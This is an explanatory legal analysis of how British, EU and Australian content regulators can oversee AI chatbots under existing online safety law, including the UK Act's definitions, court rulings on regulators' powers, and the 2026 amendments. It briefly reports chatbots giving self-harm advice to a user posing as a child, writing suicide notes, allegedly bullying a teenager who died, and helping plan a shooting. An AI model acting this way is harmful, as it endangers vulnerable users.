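# How far online content regulators can oversee AI without AI-specific powers

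## What content regulators are, and the routes by which AI output reaches people

A content regulator is a public body with legal powers over material that online services host, share or help people find. Britain has Ofcom, the communications regulator, and Australia has the eSafety Commissioner. In the European Union, the European Commission regulates the largest services. Legislators wrote the laws these bodies enforce mainly with social networks and search engines in mind. General-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products, have since become an everyday source of text, images and advice. Some of their output ends up on social networks or in search results, but much of it goes straight from the model to one person without passing through a platform or search engine. How much of this output a content regulator can oversee without new legislation depends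 first on where the regulator's powers come from.

### Why a regulator needs a legal power for what it does

A private company may do whatever the law does not forbid, but a regulator needs legal authority, usually from a statute, for each thing it does. *The Government is not the same as us*, a commentary published by AUSPUBLAW, treats this requirement as fundamental to the rule of law. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the Government Legal Department's guide for British civil servants, explains that a public body that lacks the necessary power acts *ultra vires* (Latin for "beyond the powers") and therefore unlawfully. A public body must also use its powers reasonably and for the purpose for which Parliament provided them. For example, a regulator with a power to fine social networks over illegal posts could not use it to punish an AI company for weak security at a data centre.

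People and organisations can challenge a public body through judicial review, in which a court examines whether the body acted lawfully. They can contest formal decisions, policies, guidance, delay and failure to act. A court that finds against the body may quash the decision, which removes its legal effect. In *Making good decisions* (2021), the Welsh Government lists the other remedies: orders that require or forbid some action, injunctions, declarations and damages, all at the court's discretion.

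In February 2025 the High Court quashed two Ofcom decisions against GB News, a television and radio channel that employs politicians as presenters. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code bars politicians from reading or reporting the news in news programmes, other than in exceptional cases. Ofcom had found that Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a sitting MP, broke this rule twice on his own show, once by reading out the verdict in a civil case against Donald Trump and once by interviewing a correspondent about murders in Nottingham. The judge held that the show was a current affairs programme and that Ofcom could not treat it as both news and current affairs at once (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court overturns Ofcom's decisions on breach of due impartiality rules*). According to a statement by Ofcom (2025), it then withdrew three other breach decisions against the channel and dropped six open investigations into politicians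 who presented programmes.

The GB News case concerned television, but Ofcom's mistake was partly one of classification, and a dispute over whether a chatbot is a search service would raise the same kind of question. Ofcom would have fewer options after losing a dispute online. It could respond to the GB News judgment by proposing to rewrite the Broadcasting Code, which it sets itself, but it cannot rewrite the online definitions because they are in an Act of Parliament.

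A regulator might hope to avoid the problem by asking companies to act instead of ordering them to. The eSafety Commissioner did this on a large scale. Evidence in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026) showed that the office sent online services a few hundred informal "complaint alerts" a year about the abuse of adults, compared with three or four formal removal notices in twelve months. In June 2024 an officer sent one such alert to the social network X about a post by an Australian user, Celine Baumgarten. The office's investigator had already concluded that the post did not meet the legal test for removal, but X still blocked the post in Australia. A tribunal found that the alert amounted in substance to a removal notice, so Baumgarten had a right to challenge it. The Commissioner then accepted that the statutory conditions for a notice had not been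 met. In February 2026 the Full Court dismissed the Commissioner's appeal.

eSafety can still make informal requests after that ruling, at least if they are clearly requests. In its response, eSafety called them a key tool for regulators and cited one of the judges, Justice Horan, who was inclined to think that the Commissioner's functions can extend to engaging with users and providers of internet services. But an AI company is free to refuse an informal request.

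European courts hold regulators to their legal powers in a similar way. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fees that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok owed for 2023. The Commission was entitled to charge a fee, but it had set out an essential part of the calculation in the wrong type of legal instrument. The companies still had to pay. According to *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgments, the General Court kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to twelve months after its judgments became final so that the Commission could redo them. Depending on the fault, a regulator that oversteps its powers may therefore lose its decision entirely or only have to redo it.

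### Three laws about kinds of service

Content laws place duties on providers of certain kinds of service, and the technology behind the material matters much less. Ofcom explained how this applies to AI in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (December 2025). A social network has the same duties when someone posts a harmful AI-generated image as when they post a harmful image that a person drew. A chatbot is covered if it meets the definition of a regulated service or forms part of one. Ofcom said a chatbot is not regulated if it does not let users interact with each other, does not search multiple websites or databases when it replies, and cannot generate pornography. Regulators can therefore deal with much AI-made material without an AI statute, but the same answer from the same model can be regulated in one product and not in another.

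The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, which Ofcom enforces, covers user-to-user services, where users may come across what others have posted; search services, meaning those that include a search engine; and services that publish pornography. A user-to-user or search service is covered only if it has links with the United Kingdom, such as a significant number of users there, but its provider can be based anywhere. Providers must assess and then reduce the risk that users will come across illegal content, and they have further duties where children are likely to use the service. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

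The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act regulates intermediaries, meaning services that connect people with goods, services and content from others. Their duties depend on the type and size of the service, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Basic rules apply to companies that merely carry or host material. Online platforms have further duties, including offering a way to resolve disputes. The heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms and very large online search engines, which the European Commission designates once they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Digital Services Act Decoded #1*, by Knoke, Riede and colleagues, describes how the Commission shares enforcement with national authorities known as Digital Services Coordinators. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

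Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, which the eSafety Commissioner enforces, has the broadest scope of the three. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it applies to social media, games, apps and websites, and protects users in Australia whether or not the provider has any presence there. Its broad residual category, the "designated internet service", covers many websites and apps, including some AI services. The maximum penalty under the 2021 Act was A$49.5 million.

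On 25 November 2026 the Australian Parliament passed a bill amending that law to create a "digital duty of care", a general obligation on online services to find and reduce foreseeable risks before anyone comes to harm. According to Stan's *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (2026), the duty takes effect in a year, replaces the present mix of industry codes and safety rules, and carries fines of A$109 million or up to 5 per cent of global revenue. The government's original proposal included only the first figure. The new minimum standards extend to AI chatbots, according to the government statement in ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The leader of the opposition has promised to repeal the new law if his party wins the 2028 election.

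### From developer to user, by seven routes

AI output usually reaches people through a developer and a deployer. The developer chooses the training data, trains and tests the model, and decides what it should refuse to do. The deployer puts the model into a product or service. One company often does both. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. In other cases the deployer is a bank, a school software firm or a games studio that has never trained a model and knows little about how the one it uses was made. Users may also distribute the output themselves by posting it where others will see it.

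A single model can travel down this chain in at least seven ways.

1. A user generates an image with the model and posts it on a social network, where strangers see it.
2. A social network builds the model into its own app as a chatbot, and members talk to it there.
3. A chatbot searches the web when it receives a question, and writes its answer from the pages it finds.
4. A standalone chatbot, offered as its own app or site, does neither of these things. It answers one person from what the model learned in training, and nobody else sees the exchange.
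5. The developer sells access through an API, a paid connection by which another firm's software sends requests to the model and receives its replies. That firm shows the replies to its own customers, often under its own brand.
6. The developer publishes the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the file, alter it and run it, with no further contact with the developer.
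7. The developer's own staff use the model inside the company, for example to write software or to help build the next model. The public may never see it.

Ofcom's account of the British Act is fairly firm on some of these routes. The Act covers Route 1 and places the duty on the social network. It also covers Route 2, because the chatbot is part of a user-to-user service. It covers Route 3 only if the product counts as a search service, and Route 4 only if the chatbot can produce pornography.

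In Route 5, the duties depend on the other firm's product. If that firm runs a forum, it has a forum's duties, and the developer that supplied the model may have none. In Route 6, the duties likewise depend on the product offered by whoever runs the downloaded copy, who could be a large company or someone with a powerful computer at home. Route 7 involves no service to the public, and the British Act in any case exempts services that meet its conditions for internal business use.

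The developer's work can be identical across all seven routes. The developer may have trained the model once, on one set of data and with one set of safety tests, and any weakness in that work will be present wherever the model is used. But the content regulator's authority covers only the service through which the output reaches people. This limit matters little when the harm lies in the spread of material, as with a fake intimate image that thousands of people see, because spreading material is what platforms do. It matters more when the harm arises in a private conversation or inside the developer's own offices.

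### Britain's decision to rely on existing regulators

These limits matter particularly in Britain, because in 2023 its government chose to govern AI through existing regulators. The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a statement of policy plans) published that March, proposed neither an AI statute nor an AI regulator, while the EU was preparing its AI Act. It set out five principles for each regulator to apply in its own field. Macfarlanes' *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?* lists them as safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress (people can dispute a decision and have it put right).

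Ministers planned to issue the principles without statutory force at first and have regulators apply them through guidance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023). The government argued that rushed regulation could stifle innovation. The plan also had a practical advantage, since financial and medical regulators already know their own fields. But principles without statutory force cannot enlarge a regulator's powers, so Ofcom could consider fairness or transparency only when using powers it already had. The plan therefore worked best where an existing statute covered the AI product, and offered least for general-purpose models that belong to no single sector.

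More than two years later, ministers were still defending the approach, with some caution. On 10 December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, told Parliament that existing regulation already covered AI sector by sector, then invited members to point out any gaps in the Online Safety Act on chatbots (Hersey, 2025, *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*). Eight days later Ofcom published a description of the chatbots the Act does not cover. It added that it could act only by "using the powers we have been granted", and that any changes to those powers were for government and Parliament to decide.

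There are three main positions on what should happen next. Some argue that regulators should fully use their existing powers, because these already cover much of the AI output that people see online. Others want legislators to extend content law to cover chatbots whose answers only one person sees. A third group argues that overseeing the companies that develop general-purpose models needs its own legal basis, because those companies make their most important decisions before any content exists.

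## The view that existing powers already cover much of AI

People who want regulators to make full use of their existing powers first point to how broadly legislators wrote content law. The closing definitions of Britain's Online Safety Act, which begin at section 226, define "content" as "anything communicated by means of an internet service", publicly or privately. Encountering content means reading, viewing, hearing or otherwise experiencing it. Both definitions apply regardless of who or what made the material.

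The government intended the Online Safety Bill to cover some uses of AI. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces a written answer from February 2023 in which Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, then a minister, called the bill "technology-neutral" and said this would help it keep pace with new technologies. He said it would cover search services that used AI and AI bots that interacted with users' posts, for example on Twitter.

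Legislators have a practical reason to set the same duties for content however it was made. A fake recording of a chief executive that persuades a clerk to send money to a fraudster does the same damage whether an actor or a model supplied the voice. If AI material had its own duties, a platform would have to find out how someone had made a post before it knew which duties applied, and often it could not.

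Supporters of existing powers also point to how long new laws take. The government produced the white paper behind the Online Safety Act in 2018 and 2019. Parliament passed the Act in 2023, and services had until March 2025 to finish their first assessments of illegal content. At that pace, a law on chatbots proposed today would take effect in the early 2030s.

Meanwhile, people are already using the products. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a House of Lords exchange in which a peer cited tests of ChatGPT by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In the tests, ChatGPT gave a user posing as a 13-year-old advice on self-harm within two minutes and wrote suicide notes after 72 minutes.

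New legislation can also weaken existing law. Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law, helped persuade ministers to base the Act on a duty of care. In November 2026 she told peers that bringing in something entirely new would discourage services from complying with the present rules, which Ofcom had only begun to enforce (transcript in Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026).

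### Ofcom, ministers and Sir Jeremy Wright

Ofcom set out its version of this view in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots*, published on 8 November 2024. The letter followed the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot. Users of a chatbot platform had also made chatbots that imitated real people, including two dead children, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Ofcom told companies that the Online Safety Act already applied to services where users share a chatbot's output or talk to it as a group, services where users make chatbots for each other, AI tools that search more than one website or database, and AI tools that can generate pornography. It advised these companies to prepare at once and said it was ready to fine those that failed in their duties.

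Ministers made a similar argument in late 2025. In October the government and Ofcom both told MPs that the existing powers were enough and resisted new obligations for generative AI, according to MLex's *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025). In the Lords exchange about ChatGPT on 4 November, the minister wanted to "keep away from the idea that AI services are escaping regulation". Three weeks later Baroness Lloyd, another minister, said in a written answer, included in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025), that the Act covered more than 100,000 services, many of them with chatbots.

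Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State for technology, went further in early December. She urged Ofcom to use its existing powers to protect children from chatbots and promised to support it in setting out what it expected of companies, as UKTN's *Tech Secretary demands action to protect children from AI chatbots* (2025) reports. But she was also telling MPs at the time that chatbots might need new legislation, according to Hersey's *UK could need specific AI chatbot regulation, tech minister tells lawmakers* (2025). On 12 January 2026 she told the Commons that her officials had looked for gaps in the Act and found some, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026).

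Wright has since given this view some support, telling the Lords committee on 3 November 2026 that "the Act allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". He was speaking of the Act in general and did not mention AI. The chair had asked about an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began. Wright also acknowledged a sense of "parental responsibility" for the Act, so he may not be impartial about it.

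Two other witnesses gave examples of what Ofcom might be doing but is not. Damian Collins, a former MP who chaired the committee that examined the draft bill, said Ofcom had denied that platforms have any duty to scan for illegal material. He read section 10 as creating that duty, since it requires measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious illegal content. Woods said Ofcom's codes concentrate on takedown systems and age checks, which the Act expressly mentions, and wondered whether Ofcom had been "at sea" without explicit instructions.

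If Collins is right, the consequences for AI could be large, since a duty to look for illegal posts also covers those generated by AI. But his complaint is about how much Ofcom demands of companies that already have duties under the Act. Even if Ofcom demanded more, it could not impose duties on companies outside the Act's definitions, so the reach of its existing powers depends on the wording of a few sections.

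### When AI output counts as a user's content

In section 3 the UK Parliament defined a user-to-user service as an internet service on which users may encounter content that other users generated, uploaded or shared there. A service qualifies if it has a function that allows such sharing, even if nobody uses the function, and however small a part of the service the shared content makes up. A chatbot app therefore becomes a user-to-user service when it adds a public gallery of its users' pictures, even if most users never open it.

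Every regulated user-to-user service must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and let people report it and complain. Section 9 of the Act also requires a further assessment before any significant change to the service's design or operation. A social network that plans to add a chatbot would probably have to assess the chatbot's effect on illegal content before launch.

Most of these duties concern user-generated content, which is only part of what is on the service. Under section 55, as enacted by the UK Parliament, content is user-generated only if a user generated it on the service, or uploaded or shared it there, and another user can encounter it through the service. The section also deals with automated tools in two ways.

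Section 55(4)(a) covers content that a user generates, uploads or shares by means of "software or an automated tool applied by the user". Someone who makes a fake intimate image with a model and posts it on a social network has applied a tool, so the image is that person's content. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that the test is who applies the tool, not who controls it. A picture can therefore count as the user's content even if the user made it with the network's own image generator, as long as other users can see it.

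Section 55(4)(b) treats a bot that acts on its own as a user only if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and neither the service's provider nor anyone acting for the provider controls it. So a stranger's bot that abuses people on a social network counts as a user, and its posts are user-generated content. A chatbot that the network runs itself does not count as a user, although a member can still turn its output into user-generated content by posting it.

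Parliament knew about this exclusion when it passed the bill. Parallel Parliament (2023) reproduces a Lords debate of 25 May 2023 in which the minister explained that the bill would cover malicious bots on social media and posts that people had made with ChatGPT. It would exclude bots that the provider controlled, "such as a customer service chatbot", because these were low risk and regulating them would be disproportionate. Baroness Harding replied that she did not really understand the technical difference between a customer service bot and other bots, and feared that more kinds of bot would fall outside the bill in future. Her concern was justified, because section 55 contains no test of risk and its wording applies as much to a companion chatbot used by lonely teenagers as to a customer service bot.

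Ofcom said in its 2024 letter that if a service lets users build chatbots and offer them to other users, whatever those chatbots produce is user-generated content. The person talking to such a chatbot is not the user who made it, so even a one-to-one conversation can meet the requirement that another user may encounter the content. If the company had written the same character itself, the conversation would probably fall outside the definition. Taylor Wessing makes a similar distinction between Replika, where each user has a private AI companion, and GirlfriendGPT, where users share the characters they create.

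### When AI output counts as a search result

The Act's rules for search do not require a second user. Section 229 defines a search engine as including any service or function that lets a person search more than one website or database. Under section 57, a search result is whatever the search engine presents to a user in response to a request, which can be typed, spoken or made with an image.

Under this wording, an AI summary can count as a search result if a search engine produced it in response to the user's question, even if it is neither a link nor an extract from someone else's page. For example, Ofcom said that a tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums would be a search service.

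Whether a chatbot counts as a search service may also depend on who controls the search engine it uses. Under section 229(2), a service does not "include" a search engine controlled by someone who does not control the rest of the service. Under section 226, the provider of a search service is the entity that controls the operations by which users make requests and the engine generates responses. Some chatbot companies run their own search systems, while others send queries to a search company and write answers from the results. Taylor Wessing asks whether a company of the second kind controls a search engine or merely uses one. If it merely uses one, two chatbots that look the same to the public could have different legal duties.

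### Pornography, where the Act covers private output

Part 5 of the UK Act (sections 79 to 82) applies to pornography that a provider publishes or displays on its own service. Section 79 includes material that appears by means of an automated tool the provider makes available there. Pornographic content that the tool generates in response to a user's prompt counts as published or displayed even if it is visible or audible only to that user, "no matter for how short a time".

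The provider of a standalone image generator can therefore have duties under this part of the Act even if the tool has no sharing or search function. If the service has links with the United Kingdom, section 81 requires the provider to use age checks that are highly effective at telling children from adults, so that children cannot normally encounter the material. The provider must also keep a written record of its methods and publish a summary. These duties have been in force since 17 January 2025.

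For services that are neither user-to-user nor search services, section 226(15) treats whoever makes a tool that generates content available on the service as having control over that content. That person is therefore the provider and must check ages. They cannot avoid this duty by arguing that the user or the model determined the picture.

The part excludes text-only content, so an erotic conversation with a chatbot needs no age check under these sections, however explicit it becomes. It also excludes pornography that appears in search results. Section 80 applies where pornographic content "is published or displayed", whereas Ofcom refers to tools that *can* generate it. A company could therefore argue that the section does not apply to it, but only if its filters had never failed.

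Section 79 also affects how a court might read the rest of the Act. In it, Parliament expressly covered material that only the person who prompted it can see, but did so for pornography alone. Section 55 has no such wording, and its test of whether another user may encounter the content would be odd if private output already counted as user-generated content. This contrast makes it hard to argue that the general safety duties implicitly extend to private conversations.

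A defender of wider powers could reply that legislators sometimes spell something out only to remove doubt, so its absence elsewhere proves little. The bill's history gives this some support, since Lord Parkinson said in July 2023 that a group of government amendments would "put out of doubt important provisions relating to generative AI" (Church in Parliament, *Online Safety Bill*, 2023). But section 55 has its own requirement of another user, which would exclude most private replies even if section 79 did not exist.

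The Act covers chatbots unevenly. A 15-year-old who asks a standalone chatbot for a sexual image should meet an age check, but if she asks it for advice on starving herself, the Act imposes no duty on the company unless the chatbot searches the web or shares content between users. Section 81 requires the provider to keep children away from pornography. It does not require the provider to stop an adult who has passed the age check from generating an illegal image, although the criminal law may still apply to that adult.

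### The seven routes under the Act

Applied to the seven routes by which AI output reaches people, these definitions give the following results.

| Route | Does the Act cover it? | Duties that follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A user posts AI output on a social network | Yes, under sections 3 and 55(4)(a) | The network must deal with illegal content and, if children are likely to use it, content harmful to them |
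| 2. A social network runs its own chatbot | Partly: section 3 covers the network, but under section 55(4)(b) its chatbot is not a user | The usual duties for replies that members share; age checks if the chatbot produces pornographic images |
| 3. A chatbot searches the web | Yes, if the company controls a search engine, under sections 57 and 229 | Search duties on illegal content and the protection of children |
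| 4. A standalone chatbot answers one person | Only if it produces pornographic images, video or audio, under sections 79 and 80 | Age checks and records under section 81 |
| 5. Another firm uses the model through an API | Depends on that firm's product | Whatever duties the product attracts, usually owed by that firm |
| 6. Somebody runs a downloaded copy | Depends on what that person offers to others | Whatever duties the service attracts, owed by the person who provides it |
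| 7. The developer's staff use the model internally | No: it is not a public service, and sections 5 and 80 exempt qualifying internal business services | None |

The Act is strongest on Route 1. It covers the fake images, fraudulent videos and invented recordings that strangers see on social networks, and a regulator needs no new power to deal with them. Platforms must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the worst illegal material, minimise how long it stays up, and swiftly take down illegal content once they know about it. This material accounts for a substantial part of the harm people associate with AI, and the Act's coverage of it is the best evidence for the view that existing powers already cover much of AI.

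Under Routes 5 and 6, the Act places duties on the provider of the service. Suppose a small company builds a picture app for adults on a large developer's model. Section 226(15) treats the company as controlling the pictures because it made the tool available on its app, even though it did not train the model and may have little idea why the model produces what it does. The developer knows far more about the model but will usually have no duties under the Act for that app.

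### Regulated services with unregulated output

Ministers often say that a chatbot is "in scope", but this can mean merely that the company behind it has some duties. A social network is a regulated service whether or not it has a chatbot. But if a member asks the network's chatbot about suicide in a private window, the reply is unlikely to be user-generated content, because the provider controls the bot and no other member can see the reply.

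For user-to-user services, section 59 of the UK's Online Safety Act limits "illegal content" to regulated user-generated content. Taylor Wessing notes that the Act limits "content that is harmful to children" in the same way. So a social network must act on a harmful message that one member sends to another, but it probably has no equivalent duty over the same words from its own chatbot. If a member then posts the chatbot's reply for her friends to read, the duties apply to the post.

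Section 10 of the Act partly supports the view that existing powers cover much of AI. Besides dealing with illegal content, a user-to-user service must manage the risk that people will use it to commit or facilitate a priority offence, one of the serious offences listed in the Act. That duty does not mention user-generated content. If members were privately using a social network's image generator to make sexual images of children, Ofcom could argue that the network had to manage the risk even if nobody posted the images. This is a good argument for crimes of that kind, but it would help much less with dangerous medical advice, which may break no criminal law, and would not apply to a standalone chatbot that is not a user-to-user service.

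No such limit applies to illegal content on search services, so an AI-written search result can qualify whether or not a user supplied any of it. But a chatbot with a search function answers many questions without searching, and those answers are hard to describe as content that the operation of a search engine presented to the user. In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd answered a written question about how the Act applied to conversations in which the chatbot had not searched online. She replied that the Act covered chatbots that let users share content and chatbots that search live websites, but did not say how it applied to conversations without a search.

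Even when output is of a kind the Act covers, the illegal content duties apply only if it amounts to an offence, and many offences depend on what somebody knew or intended. Under section 59, content from a bot can amount to an offence. Section 192(7) addresses whose intent matters by requiring platforms to consider the conduct and state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot, although Taylor Wessing says the Act does not expressly settle the question. The firm also suggests that it might be easier to infer intent behind a chatbot that follows fixed rules than behind a less predictable AI model.

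Section 192(7) works well for a fraudster who sets up a bot to deceive people, but less well for a company whose chatbot encourages a crime that nobody at the company wanted. In the May 2023 debate, Lord Knight asked about bots that were out of control. The minister said the answer would depend on what Lord Knight meant by "out of control" and what the bot was producing, and offered to go through worked examples with him and officials later.

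The usual remedies may also not suit a chatbot. In its letter, Ofcom recommended content moderation, swift takedown of illegal posts, and easy reporting. Taylor Wessing considers takedown and complaints systems almost certainly insufficient for chatbots. Taking down a post protects people who have not yet seen it, but the only intended reader of a chatbot's private answer has already seen it.

### Whether Ofcom's guidance was clear

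Critics complained throughout 2025 that Ofcom would not state the Act's limits plainly. In April Andy Burrows, the chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, called Ofcom's response to chatbots "muddled and confused". According to The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns*, he said Ofcom had repeatedly declined to state whether chatbots could trigger the duties on illegal content. He wanted Ofcom to say whether there were loopholes and, if so, explain how to close them.

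Mark Bunting, Ofcom's director for online safety strategy delivery, told a hearing of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that month that the legal position was "not entirely clear" in some areas. He said the Online Safety Act covered chatbots and character services in some circumstances but not necessarily all, and that merely chatting with a chatbot was "probably not a form of interaction which is captured by the Act". At the same hearing Baroness Jones, then a minister, said that "the Online Safety Act does cover generative AI". The committee's report, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), gives the date and witnesses.

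Both statements can be true, since the Act covers some generative AI and not the rest, but the committee came away thinking that the regulator and the government disagreed. In a report published by the UK Parliament that July, it complained of "contradiction and confusion" and called on ministers and Ofcom's leaders to agree on what the Act meant. The same month, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, acknowledged that the Act "may not" cover some forms of AI, as Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT.

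Ofcom replied that it had to look at each product separately, an approach Bunting described on 11 November 2025 as "case by case". Ofcom also admitted that chatbots such as ChatGPT occupied a grey area, according to *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (Figueiredo, 2025). The chair of the Commons committee was not satisfied, and the next day she told the Commons that her committee had heard conflicting evidence and asked in what circumstances the Act covered a chatbot's advice. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, repeated that it covered chatbots involving live search and contact between users (Westminster Brief, *Online Safety*).

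Legally, Ofcom had little choice but to judge chatbots case by case. A chatbot's status depends on features such as sharing, search and image generation, and a company can add or remove any of them in an update. ChatGPT also has many functions, and the Act may cover only some of them. A single answer on whether the Act covers chatbots would have been wrong for many products and might soon have become outdated for others.

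But a regulator can judge products individually and still publish the test it uses. In its 2024 letter, Ofcom listed what the Act covered but not what it left out. It did not describe the chatbots outside the Act until its explainer of December 2025, thirteen months later. It could have included much the same description in the letter, because the exclusions follow from definitions Parliament enacted in 2023. In the meantime, a parent who wanted to know whether the Act protected a child talking privately to a chatbot had little guidance beyond Bunting's "probably not".

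## The view that the content law must be extended, and the objections

People who want Parliament to extend the Online Safety Act argue that whether it covers a chatbot has little to do with how dangerous the chatbot is. Two companies might have chatbots that, under the same pressure, would both encourage a distressed user to end her life. One company runs its own search engine, and its chatbot searches the web before replying. The other company's chatbot relies on what its model learned in training. Only the first company must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The British government now bases its case for new law on a similar comparison. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), ministers explained that two chatbots posing a similar risk can have different protections because of how they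 work.

The distinction between models that search the web and models that don't is hard to defend on safety grounds. A web search can bring harmful material into an answer, but it can also bring in a helpline number, and a model that never searches can produce the same harmful text unaided. A company might also be able to escape its search duties by switching off the search function, without making anyone safer.

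The gap matters more as more people use these products. According to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in November, about two thirds of adults use chatbots, a smaller share than among children, and both groups turn to them for companionship. The government adds in its release that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, so parents and regulators find it hard to see what is going wrong. Nobody else is present to report a dangerous conversation, as a stranger might report a dangerous post on a social network.

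### How the government changed its mind

The government came to this view slowly. Several peers proposed amendments on chatbots during the Lords committee stage of the Crime and Policing Bill. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, replied that these risked duplicating and undermining parts of the Online Safety Act. Lord Bethell thanked him for the reassurance that the Act captured all chatbots, and asked whether Ofcom would confirm it in writing (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). One speaker complained that some companies said generative AI was a search service and so fell wholly within the Act, while others argued the opposite (speech also reproduced by Parallel Parliament).

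The government announced on 16 February 2026 that it would bring chatbot providers under the illegal content duties, five weeks after Liz Kendall told the Commons that her officials had found gaps. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) notes that the announcement followed Ofcom's investigation into sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot built into X. By 2 March Lord Hanson was himself proposing an amendment. Hanson and Levitt told the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that work with Ofcom had revealed an "uneven application" of the Act to generative AI.

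This reversal is good evidence that the gap is real. Ministers had strong reason to prefer a reading of the Act that required no new legislation, and they abandoned that reading after examining the question with the regulator that enforces the Act.

Many campaigners wanted more than the government offered. The Christian Institute's *Illegal content no longer tolerated under Online Safety Act* reports that when the Act's first duties took effect, the NSPCC, a children's charity, said AI already required new laws. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron, the founder of the children's charity 5Rights, proposed criminal offences for supplying unsafe chatbots and said that 45 expert organisations supported her.

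In her speech of 18 March, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Kidron described a visit to Parliament by Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell killed himself after a chatbot had, in Kidron's words, coerced and bullied him. Kidron also cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which eight out of ten chatbots would help a user plan a shooting in the United States.

Peers passed both proposals that night. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records a vote of 83 to 64 for the government's amendment, with 81 of the 83 coming from Labour. *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Kidron's offences carried up to five years in prison. The government then asked peers to drop the offences and accept its own power instead, with a duty to report on progress. On 16 April, an opponent of this exchange told the Lords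 that the progress report would "protect absolutely no one today" (Parallel Parliament).

Kidron's offences would have had a serious flaw. One would have made it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produces language promoting terrorism, and its wording did not require the company to have known or been careless. A determined user might extract one such reply from almost any large model. Because no company can make the technology perfectly reliable, a duty to assess and reduce risk suits it better. But the offences would at least have given companies rules to follow, while the government's power has no effect until ministers use it.

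### What section 216A allows

Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 took effect on 29 April, the day the Act received Royal Assent. It inserted section 216A into the Online Safety Act, under which the Secretary of State "may by regulations amend any provision of this Act" for certain purposes. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, meaning one that lets ministers change an Act of Parliament without passing another.

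The section's two purposes are to minimise or mitigate "the risks of harm to individuals in the United Kingdom" from "illegal AI-generated content" and from "the use of AI services for the ...". Ministers can also act in connection with these purposes, which gives them some latitude over supporting rules such as fees and record-keeping.

An "AI service" is any internet service "capable (or part of which is capable) of generating AI-generated content", however much of its content comes from AI. This covers ChatGPT, but also a bank's help assistant and a recipe website with a chatbot. The section spells out AI as "artificial intelligence" and leaves the meaning of "AI-generated" to the regulations.

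Among other things, the regulations may:

- require providers to assess and reduce the risk of illegal AI-generated content, and to handle reports and complaints, as social networks and search engines already must;
- apply those duties to illegal content of all kinds, even where the matching duty on existing services covers only priority offences;
- require providers to tackle fraudulent advertisements and to report AI-generated child sexual abuse material;
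- give Ofcom powers to demand information, enforce the rules, impose fines, charge fees and write codes of practice;
- let Ofcom issue special notices about AI-generated terrorism and child sexual abuse content;
- change any definition in the Act, including the definitions of user-to-user and search services.

The section also covers the private replies of a social network's own chatbot, which mostly fall outside the present duties because they are not user-generated content. The section's definition of illegal AI-generated content does not require the content to be user-generated, so ministers can regulate these replies as well as those of a standalone chatbot.

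Ministers may exempt specified kinds of AI service from specified duties and make different rules for different kinds of service or tool. They may also give themselves the power to set threshold conditions, which under the current Act decide which services have extra duties. The Home Office, Ministry of Justice and technology department said in their *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) that exemptions and thresholds would keep the regulations targeted and proportionate.

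If the regulations cover services provided from abroad, they must include a test equivalent to the existing one for links with the United Kingdom. A service can meet that test without a significant number of British users if Britain is one of its target markets, or if people in Britain can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe it presents a material risk of significant harm to them. An American companion app with few British customers could therefore be covered.

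Both Houses must approve the regulations in draft before they can become law. Under section 249 the Secretary of State must report to Parliament on progress by 31 December 2026, unless ministers have laid draft regulations before then. Section 216A does not require ministers to make regulations.

### The consultation of December 2026

On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation, *AI chatbots: closing gaps and updating the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties*, on which services the regulations should cover and what their providers should have to do. Reuters reported in *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) that ministers were asking how to close the gap, not whether to, and had proposed a new category of AI services under Ofcom.

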